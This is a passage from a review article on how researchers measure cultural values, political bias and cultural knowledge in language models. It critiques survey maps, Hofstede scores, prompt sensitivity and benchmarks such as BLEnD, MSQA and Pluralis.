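These disputes have commercial consequences in the United States. An executive order from July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is that a model should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when people ask for facts. The second is that it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not deliberately build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply. Anthropic released its paired test a month later, as the administration stepped up what Fortune (2025) called a campaign against "woke AI".

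In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain documents from vendors, including an acceptable-use policy, instructions for users, and a model or system card that summarises training, risks and evaluation results. Vendors must also give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more detail, such as system prompts and the results of bias tests.

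The guidance doesn't require a particular benchmark or a minimum score, so a vendor can submit results from a test it designed, ran and judged itself. This leaves room for better tests, but an agency comparing two vendors may receive a percentage of even-handed pairs from one and a bias score between 0 and 1 from the other, with no way to convert between them.

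## Placing models on maps of cultural values

Political tests usually compare a model with opinion in one country. To compare a model with many countries at once, researchers give it a values survey, convert its answers into coordinates on a cultural map, and find the nearest countries. These studies have repeatedly placed models near rich Western countries. Critics object that a model's position can change a lot when researchers reword the instructions or change the layout of the answers.

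### The World Values Survey map

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, politics, work and family since 1981. Liu and colleagues note that its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to make a map on which countries with similar values lie close together. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values.

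The questions cover how happy people are, whether they think most people can be trusted, whether more respect for authority would be good, and whether they have signed a petition. They also cover how important God is to them, how proud they are of their nationality, and whether they think homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The last two are about which national goals matter most and which qualities children should learn.

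Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed OpenAI models on this map. The final version, from 2024, covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and 107 countries and territories.

The researchers first standardised people's answers, so that every question had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers that account for most of the variation between people. The two leading combinations, PC1 and PC2, became the axes after a rotation that makes them easier to interpret. Finally, they rescaled each person's scores to match the published map:

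x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. To place a model, the researchers standardised its ten answers using the human averages and spreads, and applied the same weights and rescaling. They could then measure the straight-line distance from the model to each country. The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model can be close to a country on the map and still disagree with its people on many things.

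Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being" or used a similar description, and averaged the results over ten such wordings for every model except GPT-3. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and Andorra, at 0.21, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to Sweden and GPT-4 to Australia. Overall, the models were most similar to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and least similar to those in the map's African-Islamic group. All five models' answers leaned towards self-expression, but they varied more on the scale from traditional to secular values.

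An accurate description of the average person would be near the middle of the map, not near Finland. The models may have had a mistaken idea of the average person, or they may have given the answers that post-training had made more likely. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, the average distance between its answers and that country's values fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The closeness of GPT-4o's default answers to Finnish values therefore did not show that it could predict how Finns would answer.

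### Hofstede's six dimensions

Other researchers use the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It has 24 questions and produces scores for power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Each score combines the average answers to four questions. For example,

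Individualism = 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C,

where m04 is the average answer to question 4, and C is a constant that moves the scores into a range of about 0 to 100. By our calculation, changing the average answer to one of these questions by half a point changes the score by 17.5 points.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used this questionnaire to compare six models with the United States and China. They added up the gaps between a model and a country on all six dimensions and called a total of 90 or less a strong alignment. GPT-5's total gap from the United States was 76.75 when asked in English and 98.5 when asked in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, made by a Chinese company, were closer to the United States than to China in every condition, even when asked in Chinese and told to answer as Chinese people. GPT-4.1 shifted toward China when asked in Chinese,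 with a total gap of 89.25.

GPT-4.1 passed the threshold by less than one point, which is much smaller than the effect of a half-point change in one answer. Luther and Brown also chose the constants to fit the models' scores between 0 and 100, so a model's distance from a country depends partly on which other models are in the study. They met Hofstede's minimum of 20 respondents by running each model 20 times, but repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a sample of different people.

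### Asking in another language

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether prompting a model in a language such as Danish produces answers like those of Danes. The study covered Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's, the newest of which was GPT-4o. The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying people on a topic and to write the respondents' replies. The prompts did not name a country. Another model labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers then measured how well the share in favour of each topic correlated with the shares in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

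In Dutch, five of the six models matched American opinion better than opinion in Dutch-speaking countries. Three did the same in Danish and none in Portuguese. In English, all six matched the United States better than English-speaking countries as a whole. Better language skills didn't reliably improve the match. Gemma models with better skills matched local opinion more closely in all four languages, but among OpenAI's models this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched it less closely.

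Even the best correlations were only about 0.4. Much of the gap may be noise, because the models gave less consistent answers than repeated samples of people did, and consistency predicted the match with human opinion better than language skill did. Random variation limits how high a correlation can go. If a model's repeated answers correlate at 0.3 and people's at 0.8, even a model with exactly the right underlying opinions would score only about √(0.3 × 0.8) = 0.49. (These figures are our own illustration.)

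Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model could express different values in English and Chinese. But such differences don't necessarily follow the speakers' culture. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compares models' political neutrality across 16 languages and 14 topics, groups the languages that produced similar results, and checks whether the groups match a well-known division of the world into civilisations. The median agreement was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

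### When the layout matters more than the country

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the broadest critique of these methods. It challenges three assumptions behind the maps and reports tests of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all now outdated.

Placing a model on a map of cultural values assumes that its answers are stable. Khan and colleagues gave the models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the layout, either reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the layout changes often had a larger effect than that. By our calculation, 0.114 is about a third of a step on a four-point scale, so a model would exceed that amount by moving one step in the same direction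 on slightly more than a third of the questions.

The researchers also looked for values that models might reveal indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the letters. The ratings changed when the models had to explain their reasoning first, when the scale had a different number of points, and when the prompt described the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. Ratings for power distance changed little, while those for long-term orientation changed a lot.

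Not all of these changes are trivial, since a career coach might reasonably judge a letter differently from an employer. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) distinguishes between paraphrases, which models should answer consistently, and related questions, where more variation is acceptable because someone can oppose euthanasia morally and still think it should be legal. Reversing the answer options is the stronger test because it leaves the question unchanged.

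A second assumption is that similarity to a culture on a few issues predicts similarity on others. Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries, then grouped countries with similar scores. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched those based on all six only slightly better than chance, and the match became close only when they used most of the dimensions. The same was true of real survey data, so the problem is with judging cultures by a few dimensions and isn't specific to models. Still, a model's position near Finland on a two-dimensional map does little to predict its other answers.

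The third assumption is that a prompt can make a model represent a chosen culture. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. With a prompt that a program had optimised using examples, the ratio was 1.94. With either prompt, people in another country were therefore a better guide to a nation's answers than the models were.

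Part of this gap probably comes from comparing a model's single answers with national averages. To take our own example, suppose a four-point question has options scored 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and two countries average 0.45 and 0.55. A model that picks the option closest to either country's average is still about 0.12 away from it, which is more than the 0.10 between the countries. A fairer test would ask the model for a distribution of answers.

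Khan and colleagues gave an example of how a question's design can create a result. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, based on questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option and also found unequal preferences. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, and the differences disappeared.

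Given the neutral answers, the forced choices alone are weak evidence that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities. It could still treat nationalities unequally in a real decision, where it might have no neutral option.

### Comparing noise with the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this instability on the ten-question map itself. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, several small open-weight models, and AceGPT, which its developers trained for Arabic speakers. They repeated each question ten times with the same prompt, and also asked it with 30 different instructions. These combined ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they calculated

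noise-to-signal ratio = (s_repeat + s_prompt) / s_models.

Here s_repeat is the standard deviation of the repeated answers, s_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 instructions, and s_models is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 combinations of model and question that had enough answers, and above 2 for 14 of them. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini on only two, so the larger model was not necessarily more reliable. The questions about abortion and national goals were the noisiest.

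Adding the two kinds of noise makes the ratio as large as possible. Suppose the repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.4, the different instructions 0.8, and the models 1.0. The ratio is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1.0 = 1.2, which fails the test. If the two kinds of noise are independent, it is more common to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(0.4² + 0.8²) / 1.0 ≈ 0.89 and passes. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their version is an upper bound. When we recalculated the ratios from their published figures using the square root, the ratios were smaller, but about 37 of the 117 (32%) were still above 1.

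The ratio's denominator is a bigger concern. Nguyen and Ahmad call it the "cultural signal", but it measures how much models differ from one another, not how much countries differ. If a model's total noise is 0.4 and the spread between models is 0.8, the ratio is 0.5. If newer models gave more similar answers and the spread fell to 0.2, the ratio would rise to 2, even though the model's own answers were as steady as before.

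A model can also have a low ratio when its answers change often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality under 25 of the 29 alternative instructions, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models disagreed so much on this question. The ratio therefore shows whether researchers can tell models apart, but not whether they can tell that a model is closer to Sweden than to Jordan.

The table gives some of the models' positions with neutral instructions, where higher numbers mean more self-expressive or more secular values:

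| Model | Self-expression | Secular values | Median noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 |

All ten models that the researchers could place were on the self-expression side. They were scattered along the traditional-secular axis, even among models from one developer, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's score was so secular that it was off the top of the chart.

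Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Nguyen and Ahmad say that the largest shifts are comparable to the distances between countries. Some of this movement may come from models following the prompt, since an instruction to answer "directly and decisively" might produce bolder answers. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models further towards self-expression and secular values, strengthening their Western lean.

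These distances may not be comparable with those of Tao and colleagues, who fitted their map to individual respondents. Nguyen and Ahmad fitted theirs to the averages of 88 countries but then used the same rescaling formulas.

### Refusals as missing data

Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of the 12 models on the map. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions, and AceGPT refused the one about national pride. A model that always refuses shows no variation, so an analysis that counts refusals as answers could rate it as perfectly reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad treated refusals as missing answers and left the affected combinations out of their totals.

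Leaving out the questions a model refuses can distort its position on the map, because models tend to refuse sensitive questions, which are also the ones that best distinguish cultures there. Recording a neutral answer instead would be worse, since it would invent a moderate opinion that the model never gave.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also add noise. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often refused the survey's own wording. This made the question the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the ratio fell to 0.95, and the abortion question became the noisiest.

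The human data have similar gaps. Tao and colleagues left out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found that missing answers were concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. They scored each such country, and the models' answers for it, on the remaining questions. This keeps the countries that differ most from the West in the analysis, but makes their positions less precise.

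### The case for keeping surveys

Khan and colleagues say their work does not show that survey tests are "fundamentally invalid". Other researchers think better methods can fix many of the problems.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compares four small models with survey respondents in several countries. The mean squared difference between Mistral's answers and Americans' was 0.022 when the model reasoned first and its answers were sampled, but 0.188 when only its most likely output was used. The same measure was 0.009 between American and British respondents, and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. Depending on the method, the same model could therefore look Western or differ more from Americans than Iranians do from Germans. Libovický recommends letting models reason, taking dozens of samples, and reporting several measures.

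Taking only the most likely output usually made models look less similar to people. Tao and colleagues used nearly this method, so they may have overstated how far the GPT models were from some countries.

Libovický's results also raise a problem that more samples would not solve, which is that a model's answers to different questions may not go together in the way people's do. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In the version of Mistral that best matched Americans' average answers, these patterns differed from people's far more than any two countries' patterns differed from each other.

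The map's axes depend on patterns in people's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's defence that "human values are structured in a surprisingly coherent way". That coherence is a good reason to summarise people's answers with two axes, but a model's answers may not have the same structure.

Daryani and colleagues avoided several of these problems by asking models for percentages. They had GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash estimate how adults in each of 40 countries would answer the map's ten questions. The estimates placed countries an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from their most recent positions, on a version of the map where the average country is 0.40 from the centre. As evidence that the method is stable, Daryani and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found correlations above 0.96 between the percentages models gave before and after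 changes to the prompt.

This is much better than Khan and colleagues' results would suggest. The models are newer, but the task is also easier in one respect, because a model can describe disagreement within a country instead of having to choose one answer. The models contain a lot of information about national opinion, though some of it may come from the published survey. The results don't show which values the models express when nobody names a country.

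The estimates were also slightly out of date. When the prompt named no year, the models' answers matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Naming the year of the latest survey barely helped. The largest errors included those for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so results were weak for part of the world despite good average accuracy.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the survey questions on the ten topics with scenarios, then converts the models' choices back to the survey's scales so that the models can be placed on the same map. Scenarios are closer than survey questions to what people ask assistants, but each one must still measure the same value as the original question.

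### What survives the criticism

Researchers have repeatedly found the Western lean, using the ten-question map, Hofstede's questionnaire and GlobalOpinionQA, in models from American, European and Chinese developers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also reports that American values persist in Chinese models. Models lean most consistently towards self-expression, but vary widely between traditional and secular values.

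The evidence is weaker for the newest models. In Daryani and colleagues' study, three of the four models overestimated countries' self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units, but Gemini did not. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries. By our calculation, an answer at the centre of the map would have been about 0.40 units away. The models therefore didn't describe unspecified adults as the global average, although this alone doesn't show that they described Westerners.

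Models' exact positions on these maps have not been stable. GPT-4o's default answers were 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, so it is reasonable to conclude that they were more like those of Finns than those of Jordanians. But the difference of 0.01 between its distances from Finland and Andorra is meaningless when a change of tone can move some models by more than two units. Rankings of models by their distance from a country need the same caution, unless the researchers have repeated them with different wordings and reported the spread.

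The cause of the lean is also uncertain. Tao and colleagues suggested English prompts, unbalanced training data and the values of American developers as possible explanations. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data are the main cause, because the Chinese Qwen models lean the same way and AceGPT showed no sign of Arab values. But AceGPT refused too many questions to give a clear result. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked everything in English, and they acknowledge that the models might have answered differently in Chinese or Arabic.

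Even a stable position on the map would describe only how a model answers surveys. Tao and colleagues point out that people's survey answers correlate with how they behave, but caution against assuming the same of models.

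## Testing cultural knowledge and conduct

A values survey cannot show whether a model knows what schoolchildren in Morocco eat, or whether it would warn someone in Taiwan against giving a clock as a present. Researchers test cultural knowledge with factual quizzes, and conduct by describing a situation to the model or asking it for advice. Models now do very well on some of the quizzes, though much of that success depends on the format. Researchers have less evidence about conduct, partly because it is harder to score.

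### Who writes the questions

The easiest way to make a test for another culture is to translate an existing one. Global-MMLU, for example, translates an English exam benchmark. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests show whether a model can use knowledge from English sources in another language, not whether it knows what local people know. INCLUDE avoids translation by using questions from regional exams, but these cover only what examiners choose to ask.

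For the BLEnD benchmark, first published in 2024, native speakers wrote questions about food, sport, work, family, education and holidays without using search engines or language models. The researchers then translated the questions and changed the country named in each one, and local people supplied the answers. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark from 16 to 33 combinations of language and place for an open competition. The researchers recruited five people for each new place who had spent at least half their lives there.

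Using the same questions everywhere makes places easier to compare, but some questions don't fit every culture. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites a BLEnD question about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people don't celebrate it. In the extended version of BLEnD, respondents can answer that a question doesn't apply to their culture. This option identifies unsuitable questions but doesn't replace them with questions about holidays that matter there.

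Chen and colleagues had native speakers write all 1,064 questions in MSQA from sources in 11 language groups. Each question has one short answer that should not change over time. Other native speakers and subject experts checked the wording and the sources. The researchers tried the questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and human reviewers could revise or replace any that the models usually got right. Scores on MSQA are therefore low partly by design, and this filtering may have lowered them more for these three model families than for others.

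Some researchers have models do most of the writing. For the CULTURAX dataset in *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) used a small Mistral model to sort existing prompts into UNESCO's categories of culture. A small Llama model wrote more prompts for sparse categories, GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers, and the Llama model rejected answers it classified as unhelpful, harmful or dishonest. The 1,500 items include 387 on festivals but only one on opera. This method is quick, but if GPT-4.1 is wrong about a custom, the reference answer will probably be wrong too.

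### How multiple choice raises scores

BLEnD has two formats. In the short-answer format, a program compares the model's answer with the answers that local people gave, after removing differences such as accents and word endings. Ousidhoum and colleagues chose not to accept answers that are merely similar in meaning, because eating a croissant for breakfast is not the same as eating cake. In the multiple-choice format, each of the four options comes from a different country or region, and the correct one is the answer that got the most votes locally.

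These are GPT-4.1's scores, in percent, for some of the places added in 2026:

| Place | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |
| Ireland | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Basque Country | 46.0 | 53.6 | 93.2 |
| Bulgaria | 60.2 | 57.0 | 99.2 |
| France | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |

BLEnD's question about when people in a region usually have dinner shows how the gap can arise. Suppose, using invented times, that the most common answer in Spain is 21:00 and the options from other countries are 17:30, 18:00 and 19:00. A model that knows only that Spaniards eat late will choose correctly. Without the options, the same model might write 22:00 and get no credit, unless a Spanish respondent had also given that time.

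Guessing explains only part of the difference. If GPT-4.1 knew 43.4% of the Moroccan answers and guessed the rest at random, it would score about 58% on multiple choice by our calculation, far below 84.9%. It could probably rule out many of the wrong options. The short-answer scores are also too low, because exact matching rejects some good answers. When people checked one team's Persian answers, they scored the system 18 percentage points higher than automatic scoring did. The two formats also use slightly different questions, because annotators flagged multiple-choice items with more than one correct answer for removal.

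The top-ranked multiple-choice system averaged 94.8% on the new places, so this format leaves little room to distinguish between good models. The top-ranked short-answer system used a version of GPT-5.2 and looked up information about each region, but it averaged 59.5%, the same as plain GPT-4.1. Some teams scored 100% on the older questions about China. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained newer models on the 2024 questions, so their main results cover only the new places.

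### Scores on harder quizzes

CulturalBench has 1,696 human-written questions about 45 regions, including Bangladesh, Zimbabwe and Peru. According to Branco and colleagues, people scored 92.4% and models between 28.7% and 61.5%. These scores, published in 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. Models often struggled when a question had several correct answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, so some of their errors may reflect problems with the questions rather than a lack of knowledge.

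MSQA, from July 2026, has more recent scores. Chen and colleagues asked 21 models each question five times, in its original language and without options. They ranked the models by an F-score that combines two measures of accuracy:

F = 2CA / (C + A)

Here C is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly, and A is the share it got right among those it tried to answer. The table shows some of the results in percent:

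| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 49.0 |

The ranking depends on how much a wrong answer matters. Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh by F-score, but it gave fewer wrong answers than any other model because it declined so many questions. Someone planning a funeral in an unfamiliar country might prefer no answer to a confident mistake. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested for confidence were right only 20 to 50% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%.

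Declined answers may also distort the results for individual languages. Claude Opus 4.7 had an F-score of 11.3 in Chinese, compared with 43.9 for Opus 4.6. The newer model may have declined more of the Chinese questions, since a new version is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge of China. Chen and colleagues instead treat the drop as evidence of uneven cultural coverage. Comparisons between languages are also unreliable because the Japanese questions were harder on average than the Thai and Portuguese ones.

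Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the top-scoring model and the judge. As judge, it only had to check whether a response contained the reference answer, which leaves less room for bias towards its own responses than choosing the better of two essays. Its 13-point lead is probably too large for lenient marking alone to explain, but a second judge would have made the result more convincing.

MSQA supports the claim that speaking a language well is different from knowing the culture. Among the models compared, Qwen 3.5 Plus ranked second on both an English and a Chinese quiz of general facts, but eighth on MSQA. Chen and colleagues searched for English sources that directly answered the non-English questions and found them for only 43 of 913. In a separate check, however, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5, so some failures came from the language of the question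 rather than from missing knowledge.

### From facts to conduct

NormAd, the etiquette test mentioned earlier, has about 2,600 descriptions of situations, and the model judges whether the behaviour in each is socially acceptable. For example, it might judge whether a guest at a dinner party in Brazil was right to leave food on the plate. In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026) class NormAd as a test of core knowledge. That seems right, because the model only has to recognise whether somebody else broke a rule.

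Other tests come closer to what users ask for. CulturALL, from April 2026, has 2,610 tasks grounded in 51 regions. TaarofBench uses role play to test whether a model follows *taarof*, a set of Persian politeness rituals. Branco and colleagues report that models were worse than people at recognising when *taarof* is appropriate. They rightly consider the test too narrow to represent a culture, but its narrowness also makes a failure easy to interpret.

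### Pluralis

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests the advice models give about pictures. Its 6,448 prompts come from Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, and use eight languages, including English. A typical prompt pairs the text "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. Neither is a problem alone, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral.

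Local teams began with hazards they knew from their own laws, religions and customs. They wrote most of the prompts in English from a fixed template, matched them with pictures, and had native speakers translate them. Machine translation might have lost differences in politeness, so the Korean team made both a formal and a casual version of each prompt. It also rewrote some prompts as more realistic situations. Singapore supplied 3,000 prompts, 47% of the total by our calculation, so Parrish and colleagues weight each place separately when they combine scores.

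Raters judge whether each response is safe and, separately, whether it is culturally appropriate. Encouraging someone to give a clock as a gift is safe but inappropriate. Encouraging someone to take an e-cigarette to Singapore is unsafe, because Singapore bans them. Separate ratings help because a model's advice might follow a country's laws and still be rude to its people.

Three people rated each response in a sample. Parrish and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean prompts.

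The Korean result could come from a difference in raters rather than from people disagreeing more about conduct in their own language. Raters from a commercial provider judged the English prompts, while members of the research team judged the Korean ones. High agreement in the other countries doesn't necessarily show a shared national norm either. The ratings for Bangladesh came from three volunteers. For Singapore, Parrish and colleagues describe Malay and Tamil rater groups but none for the Chinese majority.

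### What the automated evaluator missed

Parrish and colleagues built an automated evaluator to rate more responses than people could. Several language models rate each response, and another breaks ties. The researchers adjusted the evaluator's instructions using cases where its ratings differed from people's, which improved its accuracy in rating cultural appropriateness by 18.9% in relative terms.

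Even so, the evaluator missed 61 to 68% of the violations that people had found in the responses of models that made few mistakes. It overcounted violations for models that made many, so it can distort comparisons between models as well as their individual scores. Parrish and colleagues recommend using it to sort responses for human review, not to replace the reviewers.

The researchers tested three unnamed models with downloadable weights and graded each relative to one of the three. The grades are very uncertain. The weakest model got the worst possible score for cultural appropriateness on Tamil prompts from India, but its grade ranged from "excellent" to "poor" depending on which judge they used. The samples also look small, since by our calculation every score for Pakistan corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 16 or 17.

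The models' answers to the same prompt also varied. When the researchers collected three responses per prompt, all three got the same rating for cultural appropriateness in 72 to 83% of cases. The main results use only one response per prompt, so they show roughly how often models fail but are a poor basis for ranking them.

A bad score on Pluralis could mean that a model didn't recognise an object, couldn't write the language, or didn't know the custom, and each problem needs a different remedy. In a separate check of three leading commercial models, all three mistook camphor cubes in a picture for sugar when a user asked in Tamil whether the cubes were safe to eat, an error that familiarity with Indian households might have helped prevent. A model used to rate the quality of responses judged 18 to 29% of the non-English ones ungrammatical everywhere except Taiwan, compared with less than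 2% of the English ones.

### Culture beyond trivia

Many researchers object that even a perfect quiz would measure only a small part of culture. Branco and colleagues say that a list of novelists and monuments shows what outsiders can look up, not what members of a group consider their own. Most Portuguese people live in buildings of three to seven floors, for example, but don't regard this as part of their culture. Questions about what people "usually" do, on the other hand, invite clichés.

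Branco and colleagues also criticise quizzes on which ordinary models already score well, since these cannot distinguish a model specially trained for a culture. This is a fault for a developer comparing models, but someone who only wants to know whether a model understands Portuguese holidays can learn that from a test that every model passes.

Some test questions name the country, but people rarely begin a request with "in Spain", so a model has to work out which customs apply. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, by Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) at Google, makes this a separate part of the test. A model should first detect whether culture matters to the request. It should then identify the relevant culture from clues such as dialect or earlier messages, and ask or give several answers if the clues are insufficient. The researchers judge the content of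 the response only after these steps, by its accuracy, its coverage of variety within the culture, and its suitability for the situation.

For example, a user might ask how to disagree with their boss in a meeting. A quiz could test whether the model knows that Dutch workplaces tend to be direct, but under this framework the model should first find out where the user works. A question about a typical breakfast in India tests whether the model covers variety. An answer that mentions only northern flatbreads would lose credit for leaving out the *idli* and *dosa* of the south.

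Dev and colleagues don't want to reduce all this to one number, because a company launching a product only in Japan may not care how many countries a model can discuss, while a global company would. Dev and colleagues have not yet tested any models this way, so nobody knows whether raters would agree on the scores. Some of the answers they give as good examples also rely on the kind of national generalisation that Nejadgholi and colleagues warn against, such as that the Dutch are direct and the Japanese are indirect.

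The framework also needs knowledge that isn't online. Dev and colleagues recommend working with communities to record local rituals, dialects and norms. They also recommend using a varied group of raters, because otherwise a model might seem fluent only because it meets the dominant group's expectations. They warn that communities may regard some traditional knowledge as private or as their property, so researchers should form partnerships with them rather than just collect data.

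*Culture is Everywhere* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that fixed reference answers cannot capture culture as something people practise, because people disagree about what a good response is. Mushtaq and colleagues use 175 open questions without reference answers and measure how evenly a response draws on different cultural perspectives, from 0% (only one) to 100% (all equally). GPT-4o scored 13% by default and 94% when several copies of the model each represented a different culture.

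That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a system with one speaker per culture will almost inevitably produce an even mixture. The score doesn't show whether people from those cultures would accept what the model wrote on their behalf. An even mixture also isn't always useful, since the user in Japan who needs to apologise to a colleague doesn't want to know how people apologise everywhere else.

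### When no single translation is right

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that for some concepts no reference translation could be faithful. One of their examples is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's hard work. Its meaning depends on who is speaking to whom, and it can express hierarchy or a sense of debt. If a test's reference translation is always "good job", a model that always writes "good job" gets full marks, even though that translation loses these distinctions.

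They state the idea mathematically. A language model can represent each use of a phrase as a point, so that all its uses form a cloud. A good translation should match the centre of the cloud, which is roughly the phrase's average meaning, and also preserve which uses are close to each other. Hsieh and Lian call two concepts unalignable if every possible mapping τ between their clouds fails at least one of these requirements:

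min over τ of max{V₁(τ)/ε, V₂(τ)/δ} > 1

Here V₁ is the error in the centre, V₂ is the error in the arrangement of uses, and ε and δ are the largest errors the researchers will tolerate. Whether a concept counts as unalignable therefore depends on these tolerances and on the model that supplies the points.

The argument covers only some concepts, such as honorifics, grammatical markers of how a speaker knows something, and words whose meaning has changed over centuries. The evidence that these concepts cause models' failures is still weak. In a preliminary test of Gemini 2.5 Flash with ten sentences per language, language family predicted translation quality no better than the amount of available data did, so more data might fix some of the failures.

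The argument is more convincing as a criticism of scoring than of translation. A translator can explain *xīnkǔ le* in a sentence, or vary the translation to suit the situation. A benchmark could also give a reference answer for each situation, though this would take more work.

### Whose culture counts as the country's culture

Most benchmarks also assume that each question has one right answer within a culture. *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 benchmarks and found that 97.1% focused on the majority's view. By our calculation, that leaves only three that accounted for diversity within a group. The benchmarks mostly defined groups by region (37.9%) or language (28.9%).

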